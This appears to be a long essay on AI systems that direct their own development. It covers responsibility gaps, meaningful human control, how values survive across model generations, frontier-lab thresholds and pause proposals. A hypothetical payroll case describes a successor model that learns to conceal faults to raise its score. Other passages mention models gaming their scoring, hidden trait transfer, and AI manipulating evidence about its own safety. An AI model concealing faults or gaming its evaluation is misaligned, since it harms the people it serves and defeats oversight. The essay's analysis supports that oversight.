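In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the technology will affect and what the values at stake mean. For cookies, the main value was informed consent. The researchers decided that people consent only if they know what a site is doing, understand it and are free to refuse. Designers also have to consider people who never use the technology, such as patients whose doctor types their records into a computer.

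In the empirical investigation, designers study people through interviews, surveys and experiments. Many people say they value privacy but still click "accept" every time, and a designer needs to know both.

In the technical investigation, designers examine which features of a technology help or hinder a value, and then build features that support it better. Friedman's team compared how web browsers handled cookies in the late 1990s, then built a tool for the Mozilla browser that let users see when sites were setting cookies.

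Dignum describes how engineers can make a value testable by deriving a norm from the value and a requirement from the norm. For example, if the value is honesty, the norm might be that an AI system reports its own mistakes. The requirement might then be that it reports at least 990 of 1,000 faults that testers have planted. Engineers can use these links to work out what to build and to trace each requirement back to the value it serves.

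All of this assumes that people choose among designs. Someone has to interpret the survey, pick a feature and reject the alternatives. Gabriel and Ghazavi advise technologists to think about values early, and to consider whether to build the technology at all, because they will have fewer options later. If AI comes to direct its own development, people may no longer make the decisions this advice is meant to guide.

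In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward A. Lee thinks people never had that much choice. He calls the belief that technology results from deliberate human decisions "digital creationism". In his view, engineers are only "agents of mutation". Their tools and other people's code shape a program more than their intentions do, and its success depends at least as much on the culture that receives it. Lee quotes the French philosopher Alain, who observed that boat builders in Brittany copy the fishing boats that come back, so one could say that the sea designs them.

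Lee is right that engineers can't decide whether a product succeeds. But only products that people release can succeed, and a designer who knowingly releases a defective one is to blame when it fails. Lee himself concludes that people should nudge the process, since gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. If nudging can change the direction of technology that much, people have a good deal of control over it.

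### The argument that nobody is responsible

A sceptic could turn the prospect of self-developing technology into an argument against design ethics:

1. People answer only for what they can control.
2. If technology controls its own development, no person controls it.
3. Therefore, no person answers for what it becomes.

It would be unfair to blame someone for an earthquake, but people can have control over other harms long before they occur. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he hits someone, but we blame him because he could have decided not to drive. A company that starts a process it can't steer likewise answers for starting it, if it could have foreseen roughly where the process would lead. The inventors of the transistor also helped make advanced AI possible, but they couldn't have known that in 1947. An executive who hands research over to AI in 2026 can't plead ignorance,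 because writers such as Good, Vinge and Kurzweil have described the possible results for decades. People who publicly predict that technology will escape human control have shown that they foresaw it.

Some kinds of responsibility also require less control than others. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) distinguishes three kinds: being open to blame or punishment, being the person who can explain a decision, and having acted in a way that expresses one's own values. The law makes similar distinctions. According to *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention, while some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal link. The owner of a tiger may have to pay for the damage it does even if he locked the cage carefully. People could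 therefore owe compensation for damage done by a self-developing technology even if they don't deserve blame for it.

The second premise is ambiguous: it is true if nobody can intervene any longer, but false if machines choose the goals while people can still stop them. In the latter case, somebody would still be paying for the chips and the electricity, and would be choosing to continue with every budget. They would be responsible for what the process did, as an owner is responsible if a dog on a lead bites someone.

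Failing to stop something can also be a choice if a person knows about the danger, is able to act and has a duty to do so. A night guard who ignores a fire is responsible in a way that a sleeping neighbour is not. Responsibility is harder to assign when many people share the power to stop something. Suppose ten directors could halt a project by majority vote, and all ten let it continue. None of them could have stopped it by changing only their own vote, so each can plead that their vote made no difference. But each could have argued for a halt, and together they could have ordered one, so each bears a share of the responsibility.

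Even if the inevitability claim is true, people still answer for their own actions. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza illustrate this with a learner who turns right in a car with two sets of controls. Her instructor would have turned right if she hadn't, so she couldn't have made the car go anywhere else. But she steered it for her own reasons, which Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control, so she is responsible for the turn. An engineer who gives an AI the power to set its own goals is responsible in the same way, even if a rival would have done it a month later.

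The sceptic's argument therefore works only if nobody at any stage could have foreseen or affected the harm. A more realistic worry is that people will make every important decision without understanding what they are deciding.

### Responsibility gaps

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this worry the responsibility gap. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for design faults and the operator for misuse. But a learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so neither may be able to predict or control what it does. Matthias argued that it can therefore cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Society would then have to give up such machines or live with the gap.

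Kozlovski discusses the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by one of Uber's self-driving test cars in Arizona in 2018. The designers, the programmers, the safety driver, Uber and the legislators who had allowed such tests could all have been blamed. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her job was to watch a car that nearly always drove itself without trouble, and people are bad at staying alert in such jobs. Blame tends to fall on the last person who could have intervened, even if others had more control over the risk.

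Kozlovski notes that philosophers dispute whether true responsibility gaps are possible. In Herzberg's case, ordinary carelessness explains much of what went wrong. AI that designs AI is more likely to produce a real gap. Dignum asks for a clear chain of responsibility from a system's decision back to its user, owner, manufacturer and developer, but when one model trains the next, some links in that chain are machines.

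### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define the kind of control that would prevent such gaps. In the debate about autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners had agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Having a person in the loop isn't enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on controls very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the idea of guidance control and arrived at two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

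A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts about its surroundings. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that on this theory the machine's behaviour has to vary with people's reasons, so a causal link between person and machine isn't enough. If passengers in a self-driving car want to get home quickly but safely, the car should drive faster on an empty motorway and slow down near a school, without anyone touching the controls.

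A system meets the tracing condition if people can trace what it does to at least one person involved in its design or use. According to Kozlovski, that person must understand what the system can do and recognise their moral responsibility for it. The person also needs suitable training and a practical way to act on that responsibility, so a company can't meet the condition by picking someone to blame afterwards.

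Neither condition requires people to make every decision, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven believe that very autonomous systems can remain under human control. Automated execution can clearly meet both conditions. Automated direction might meet them too, if the machine's goals responded to human reasons and somebody understood how it chose them. But the machine's speed would make that understanding hard to maintain.

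### An engineer approves a goal she does not understand

Suppose a company uses its current AI model to train a successor that will run payroll for other businesses. The current model proposes training the successor to complete as many tasks as possible without a person having to step in. An engineer reads the summary, sees excellent test scores and approves. She doesn't realise that people step in only when they hear about a fault, so the successor can also raise its score by not reporting faults, which it learns to do. Months later it leaves a serious error unreported, and ten thousand people don't get paid.

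Gabriel and Ghazavi quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if people use a machine whose operation they can't effectively interfere with, they need to be sure that the purpose they give it is one they "really desire". In the payroll case, a machine also proposed the purpose, and the only person who checked it looked at the scores.

The successor fails the tracking condition because it responds to its score rather than to the company's reasons. The company wanted fewer interruptions because it assumed that the work would be done well. A system that responded to that reason would interrupt people more often when more was going wrong. Testers could have discovered the failure by planting some serious faults and counting the reports.

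The system also fails the tracing condition, because the engineer had the authority to approve the goal but did not understand it. The two failures don't always occur together. If the goal had happened to be harmless, the successor might have passed the tracking test, even though the engineer still would not have understood the goal.

Somebody can still be to blame when tracing fails. If the engineer knew she didn't understand the goal and had time to ask, she was careless. She is to blame for approving it without understanding it, but not for intending the concealment. But if the company expected her to approve 200 goals in an eight-hour day, she had less than two and a half minutes for each, and the manager who set that pace is more to blame than she is.

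If nobody could have understood the goal even with a month to study it, the important decision was to use a training process that nobody understood. Whoever made that decision could foresee errors of this kind, though not this particular one, because researchers have documented many models that exploited flaws in their scoring. Similarly, a fireworks manufacturer can foresee fires without knowing whose house will burn. So there is no responsibility gap here, although the person responsible may be several levels above the one who signed.

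Even perfect understanding would leave some choices open. The payroll company has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each real fault the system reports. Kozlovski argues that the reasons people weigh don't always favour a single option. Five and ten false alarms per fault might both be reasonable limits. If the older model picks one of them, the choice is consistent with human reasons, but no person has made it. A machine that directs development would make thousands of such choices. Even if each is defensible, the resulting technology could be one that nobody would have chosen.

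### Pope Leo's warning about blaming the machine

The workers who weren't paid might want to blame the model. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who argued in 2004 that an AI system can count as a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Others have proposed giving AI systems legal personhood, so that they could own property or appear in court.

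Pope Leo XIV warned against this at a Vatican meeting with AI scientists on 30 October 2026. He said that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and leaving victims to confront "a faceless entity", according to the English version in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. Leo wants developers of AI agents to bear clear responsibility for what the agents do, according to AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026).

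In the payroll case, if the model were a legal person, its maker could tell the workers to sue the model, which owns nothing. A law could require the model to carry insurance, and the workers would then get their money. But the company would have little reason to be more careful unless it paid the premiums and they rose after each failure. Companies are legal persons too, but people tolerate this partly because courts can question and punish the people who run them.

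Leo also said that machines are tools that don't feel joy or pain. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim. If a model could suffer, people might owe it protection, but the company that trained it would still be responsible for the training.

Leo XIV also directly rejects the inevitability claim in the official Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). He says that the future of AI is not predetermined and that people have a responsibility to guide, change and, when necessary, refuse its applications. He wants decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force to stay under effective, informed and responsible human oversight. This is close to what the tracing condition requires. The payroll engineer's approval would not have qualified, because she was not informed.

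### How many generations a value survives

If the descriptive claim is true and machines do most of the designing in future, the choices of today's designers can matter more, even though people will design less. Those who choose the goals of the last system under human direction may influence every system that descends from it.

This is possible only if a model can carry values. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) argue that AI agents can, against philosophers who hold that technology is neutral and that only its users have values. They define holding a value as ranking some options above others, and an AI agent, unlike a bridge, chooses between options. They cite experiments with text-based games in which agents with a built-in model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one. On their definition, a value passes from one model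 to the next if the new model ranks the options as the old one did wherever that value matters.

Models can pass on traits in ways that are hard to notice. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The data contained no reference to owls, so an engineer who read all of it would have found nothing wrong. The preference carried over only when both models had started from the same base model or closely matched ones.

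Suppose a value has a 99% chance of surviving each generation, independently of earlier generations. Its chance of surviving n generations is then 0.99^n, or about 49% for 70 generations. If checks catch nine in ten losses and engineers repair every loss they catch, the chance of losing the value falls from 1% to 0.1% per generation. Its chance of surviving 70 generations then rises to 0.999^70, or about 93%.

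Designers usually care about more than one value, so the table also gives the chance that ten values all survive, assuming each is kept or lost independently.

| Losses that checks catch | One value survives 70 generations | Ten values all survive 70 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 93% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 93% |

At one new model a year, 70 generations would take longer than the designers' careers, but at one a week they would take sixteen months, and people would have to do all this checking and repairing very quickly.

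Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Some values may be much more durable than others. Suppose half of them are so common in human writing that models never lose them, while the other half survive each generation with probability 0.98. The average survival probability is still 0.99 at the start, but a value picked at random now has a 62% chance of lasting 70 generations, so in this case the forecast of 49%, which assumes independence, is too low.

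The forecast is too optimistic if the older model also checks its successor. A model that fails to pass on a value because of a blind spot may overlook the loss for the same reason. Checks that catch nine in ten of the losses testers plant might catch only half of the real ones, and the value's chance of surviving 70 generations would fall from 93% to 70%. The same problem affects Good's condition that the machines stay docile.

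A value can also fade gradually. Suppose each model gives honesty 1% less weight than the model before it, and engineers set an alarm to go off whenever the weight drops by more than 5%. If they compare each model only with its predecessor, the alarm will never go off, even though honesty will have lost half its weight after 70 generations. Comparing each model with the original would set off the alarm at the sixth generation. Engineers should therefore keep the first model and its tests, and people should control both.

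Preserving a value more reliably is good only if the value is good. With strong checks, a mistake made by the first designers would also have a 93% chance of surviving 70 generations. If people in the eighteenth century could have preserved their values this way, many would have preserved slavery. Designers therefore have reason to protect people's ability to correct the system at least as carefully as any particular view of what is good.

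### Designers who use AI to design AI

People choose the value that the calculation starts with, but AI may already influence their choice. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 designers to imagine an AI product that would help designers three years from now. Each participant picked one value, such as privacy, trust or sustainability, from a list of ten and had twenty minutes to sketch a product around it using ChatGPT or similar tools. The researchers then interviewed them for 45 minutes. The participants had between 2 and 24 years of experience, but only four had designed AI products professionally.

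One of them, a design lead who wanted to support human creativity, used ChatGPT to produce ideas and told the researchers, "I couldn't tell where my own values ended and ChatGPT's began." Sixteen of the 18 designers had trouble turning their value into anything concrete. Thirteen accepted suggestions too readily at first, because the AI seemed to be an expert on AI. One of them later realised that this meant "letting one AI define the possibilities for another".

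Some sketches conflicted with the values that their designers had chosen. One product was meant to promote autonomy, but it automatically checked whether designs met a company's standards, and the sketch included no way to overrule it. Another participant worried that if ChatGPT made too many decisions about the concept, the finished product might make too many decisions for its users.

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues suggest that AI tools also narrowed the choice of values, since most participants chose efficiency, which the tools serve easily. The evidence for this is weak. One participant chose efficiency because of tight deadlines at work, and the study had no comparison group that worked without AI. Designers may also struggle to make values concrete with only pen and paper. One participant even found that explaining creativity to ChatGPT several times made its meaning clearer.

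The study shows that experienced designers can lose track of where an idea came from within twenty minutes. The payroll engineer would be in a worse position, because she was judging a finished proposal and had no sketch of her own to compare it with. The study can't show that values pass from a tool into the AI that people design with it, because nobody built any of the products.

The participants were better at noticing that something was wrong than at describing what would be right. One felt, before being able to explain why, that the AI's suggestions gave users only the appearance of choice. Before opening an AI tool, designers can therefore list what the system must never do, such as hide a fault, and turn each item into a test. Some participants also found problems when they made themselves pause before accepting a suggestion. Pausing is easy in a twenty-minute exercise, but it would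 be much harder for a company whose models were training successors every week.

### What to do under each claim

If machines will take over technological development but people could still prevent it, a designer's refusal matters. The most important decisions to keep are which goals to pursue and what counts as a better model, because whoever makes them directs the rest of the work. Designers can let AI do nearly all of that work, as long as somebody understands each goal well enough to explain it and has the time and authority to reject it.

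If the takeover is inevitable, designers can't prevent it by refusing to build the system, but they can still influence how it happens. They can choose the first system's values carefully, test later models against the original and keep the power to correct them for as long as possible. They are also responsible for their own part in it. The claim that the takeover is inevitable doesn't imply that every version of it is equally likely or equally bad, so it doesn't justify skipping the tests.

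If technology ought instead to take over its own development, designers have a reason to help. They also have a reason to be careful, because an engineer can't tell whether a model will be a worthy successor without knowing what goal it is learning. People who expect to merge with AI have a similar reason to care what they will merge with.

If all three claims are false, people will keep directing technology, and the same precautions will still prevent ordinary failures like the one in the payroll case. A designer can therefore adopt most of these precautions without knowing which claims are true.

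The claims have conflicting implications mainly for whether designers should hand over the choice of goals. Suppose that refusing would prevent 20 units of harm if the takeover is avoidable, and lose 1 unit of benefit if it is not. Refusing is then the better choice if the chance that the takeover is avoidable is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The case for refusing is weaker if a much less careful rival would do the work instead. If that raised the loss from 1 unit to 10, the chance would have to be above one third. Designers at competing companies could reduce the loss again by refusing together, or by supporting a law that binds all of them.

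## Rules and company commitments on AI that designs AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, brought AI researchers and other scholars to Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. The participants drew up 23 principles for AI. Under the twenty-second, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could quickly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

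Thousands of people signed the Asilomar AI Principles, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018. But the principles don't specify which measures count as strict, who checks them, or what a company should do if it can't meet them. The rules biologists drew up in 1975 were much more specific.

AI companies began making more detailed commitments in 2023, when METR proposed that they adopt safety policies. A company uses such a policy to name a dangerous ability in advance and describe the precautions it will take when a model has it. Anthropic published the first that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. Critics of the Asilomar meetings had complained that experts were making rules for themselves and leaving the public out. The same complaint applies to these policies, since each company writes its own and can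 change it.

### Three thresholds for automated research

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI set thresholds for AI that does AI research. Each considers whether AI could replace its researchers and whether AI has sped up progress.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. A model crosses the policy's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it sees, or expects to see, AI's overall capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. This pace must also be double the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automation must be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

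In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3, or 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. A company could therefore double the speed of its work on algorithms and still fall short of the threshold.

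In July Anthropic said that this test would not count AI's contribution as an acceleration if the overall pace of progress stayed the same. For example, if progress without AI fell to half its old pace and AI doubled it again, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the overall pace would be unchanged. Anthropic excludes this case because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. Such a test can miss a large transfer of work from people to machines.

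Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, has two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI development. A model reaches the lower one when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google gives no number for this acceleration. A model reaches the higher one when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google tests for dangerous abilities with a safety margin, and may also use data on its own progress because no outsider, it reasons, is likely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research.

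OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that it "remains the foundation" for how the company manages the most serious risks. Under the framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

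The table compares each company's most demanding threshold, except that Google's test of speed belongs to its lower one.

| Company | AI replaces researchers | AI speeds up progress | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All research scientists and engineers | Twice the earlier rate | More monitoring, security research and reporting |
| Google DeepMind | Any team improving AI capabilities | "Substantially" faster | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or risky internal use |
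| OpenAI | A superhuman research scientist | Five times the 2024 rate | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The same acceleration could cross one company's threshold but not another's. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a twofold acceleration, and even the top of its range, threefold, would be well below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

Google's safety case is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google needs one before it releases a model over either threshold or uses it internally in a way it considers high-risk, but it can continue developing the model without one. Google also recommends security levels from a scale devised by the think tank RAND, but can accept a lower level if it judges this adequate, for example because rivals protect similar models no better. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*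 welcomes the latest changes but finds that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI has the strictest written rule, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the company has never defined safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news story *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

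The companies' thresholds are much better at detecting when AI carries out research than when it directs research, because none of them tests who chooses the goals. AI at Google would probably cross the speed threshold if people chose every research question and it did the rest ten times as fast as people had, but not if it chose every question and worked no faster. A model that could replace every researcher would have to choose research questions too, but the companies would learn this only at the end of the process.

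### What Anthropic keeps for people

Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the principles Anthropic has published for Claude. The company calls this an "eyes on everything" state. It also plans to examine its models' internal workings and to test whether its methods would catch a model with bad goals.

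At Anthropic, people still decide whether to continue. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide what follows from it. If their case for continuing depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. At least one outside expert must review any report on a model over the threshold if Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge it.

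These are sensible arrangements, but the people will rely on AI for much of the monitoring. Anthropic recognises this danger and recommends that companies at this stage consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence about their own safety. This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research, though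 it admitted that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model over the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it could make a strong case for safety or no longer had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety. It would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

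This leaves out what is probably the most dangerous case, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this is true of every company.

Anthropic is right that it can't stop a race by itself, but a promise to pause also affects what rivals expect. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to build a dangerous system, holding back was the better choice for each company only if it thought the other would probably hold back too. A company that withdraws its promise to pause gives rivals less reason to expect it to hold back. The new promises can't do much to replace the old one, because they depend on strong evidence about competitors, most of which AI companies keep secret.

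### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its own research had shown that people estimate such effects badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also found that Anthropic's argument had left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research dangerously before it could do all of that research.

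METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field of research. This evidence existed because the model had been on sale for months. It would not exist for a model that a company had only just begun to use for its own research, so a reviewer would have to rely on the written argument alone.

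By November the answer was much less clear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers at METR and Anthropic who worked on the question leaned towards thinking the models had not.

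Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, an unusual place for such a statement, that it had met the threshold. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a sharp acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. The next day it stated that the company had met it, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The last two statements are compatible because expected progress counts under the policy.

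Counting expectations is wise, because benchmark scores come out after the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check the expectations. Anthropic made METR leave out material that included forecasts for future models, and Zinner notes that the company has not said which models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. As for what it will do differently, Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

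Tests alone are unlikely to settle such questions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. In September, Anthropic proposed three other measures that companies could publish in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much AI research AI does, how well people can oversee and interrupt AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The oversight figures would come closest to showing who is in charge, because they concern whether people can still stop the agents.

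### The proposal for a verifiable pause

In its June essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. It expected to take part if other leading developers did so in a way that everyone could verify, and it promised to help build the means of verification.

The case for a pause is that it would give researchers time to learn how to control such systems, and society time to adapt. If small faults in today's models grow as each model builds the next, people will need to find them before development becomes too fast to follow. Preparing for a possible pause would also help, because companies can't create a system of inspections during an emergency.

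Anthropic also described the difficulties of a pause. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and prove that they had stopped. They would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. Any company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos. Even after finding a data centre, an inspector can't easily tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

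Anthropic cites a precedent, the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors watched both sides destroy them, which shows that bitter rivals can verify a ban. But the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. Anthropic adds that such arrangements took decades to build, which is longer than AI companies have.

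A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change which company leads. That is likely if the pausing company's rivals are close behind. The objection is weaker against a short pause, or one meant to test whether other companies will follow.

In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded less open to the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He now wants to slow development, as he first proposed in September.

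### The November statement and the speed limit

In November 2026 the organiser of the Asilomar conference, the Future of Life Institute, and its chairman, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The institute headed its statement "Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement". Anthropic had itself warned in a June essay that such AI might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems.

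Amodei's essay, which appeared on 30 November, contains Anthropic's best answer to the charge, whether or not he meant it as a reply. He wants competitors to copy the company's precautions, and denies that its strategy is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says competitors do copy them when job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of its precautions. He thinks this works better when Anthropic leads, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

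Rivals might plausibly copy a company's precautions when these are easy to adopt, but they seem less likely to copy restraint, which slows a company down. Publishing risk reports might help them hire better staff, but a long pause would make them fall behind.

Amodei also announced that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could become longer. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

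The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that self-improving AI might need only six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level. A 14-day wait for each generation would total twelve weeks. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down instead of stopping.

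Häggström is right that two weeks is little time to understand a new model, but a fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. A 14-day wait hardly delays a company that takes four months to build each model, but it would triple the length of each round if AI could build a better model every week. If each model has to help build the next, the wait allows at most 26 rounds a year, however fast the machines are. It can therefore prevent the ever shorter rounds that lead to infinite growth in the equations.

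The two-week wait has a major limitation because older models can keep working on the next one during that time. Anthropic loses only the newest model's advantage over the previous one. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

### What governments require

A recital in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible source of systemic risk. Recitals explain the law but impose no duties. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice published in 2025. The code requires them to assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and counts AI that creates or improves other AI on its own as one way to lose control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a set of risk tiers for each of the four kinds.

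But under the code, companies decide how much risk is acceptable. As adopted, neither the code nor the Act limits how much AI research AI may do or requires a wait before a new model helps build the next one. Neither addresses whether a person must choose the goals of that research. The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so lawyers can dispute how far it covers a model that a company uses only for its own research.

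A California law passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. It would therefore cover a model that does AI research before any customer has seen it. However, the law sets no threshold for automated research.

The main new nationwide instrument in the United States is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Amodei writes that it encourages companies to admit outside evaluators much as Anthropic does. Evaluators with such access could find out how much of a company's research AI has taken over, but their findings would not by themselves limit AI's role.

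Amodei wants Congress to go further. In June he asked for mandatory tests covering automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he proposed a legal version of the speed limit, with a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each model helped build the next, this would allow only four to six rounds a year. It would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, so the company would not fall behind them by waiting. Chinese companies would not have to wait, and to deal with them Amodei proposes talks on AI safety and continued US limits on chip exports.

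## Whether singularity claims distract from other questions about AI design

Some critics think that AI that designs AI already gets too much attention, and that this distracts from harms people suffer now, such as biased software and surveillance. Others object that talk of technology taking over hides the role of the companies and investors who make the decisions, or that it repeats the promises of religious prophecy. Someone could accept any one of these complaints and reject the others.

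### Attention to present harms

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collect examples of the first complaint. The editors of *Nature* argued in 2023 that talk of an AI doomsday distracts from the risks AI poses today. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, known for her work on racial bias in face recognition, called such warnings a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) similarly thinks people overestimate the danger of an armed AI that sets its own goals, and greatly underestimate deepfakes and the loss of privacy. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that wealthy groups in the global North treat extinction as the most important risk, while present harms such as misinformation do more damage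 in the global South.

Swoboda and colleagues restate the complaint as an argument. According to this argument, talk of extinction distracts people from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.

One paper finds little evidence that talk of extinction distracts from other questions about AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks but signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. These examples cannot show what lawmakers would have done if they had heard less about extinction, and one of the paper's co-authors works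 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. But California later passed a law on catastrophic risks, which suggests that a legislature can deal with those as well as problems like deepfakes.

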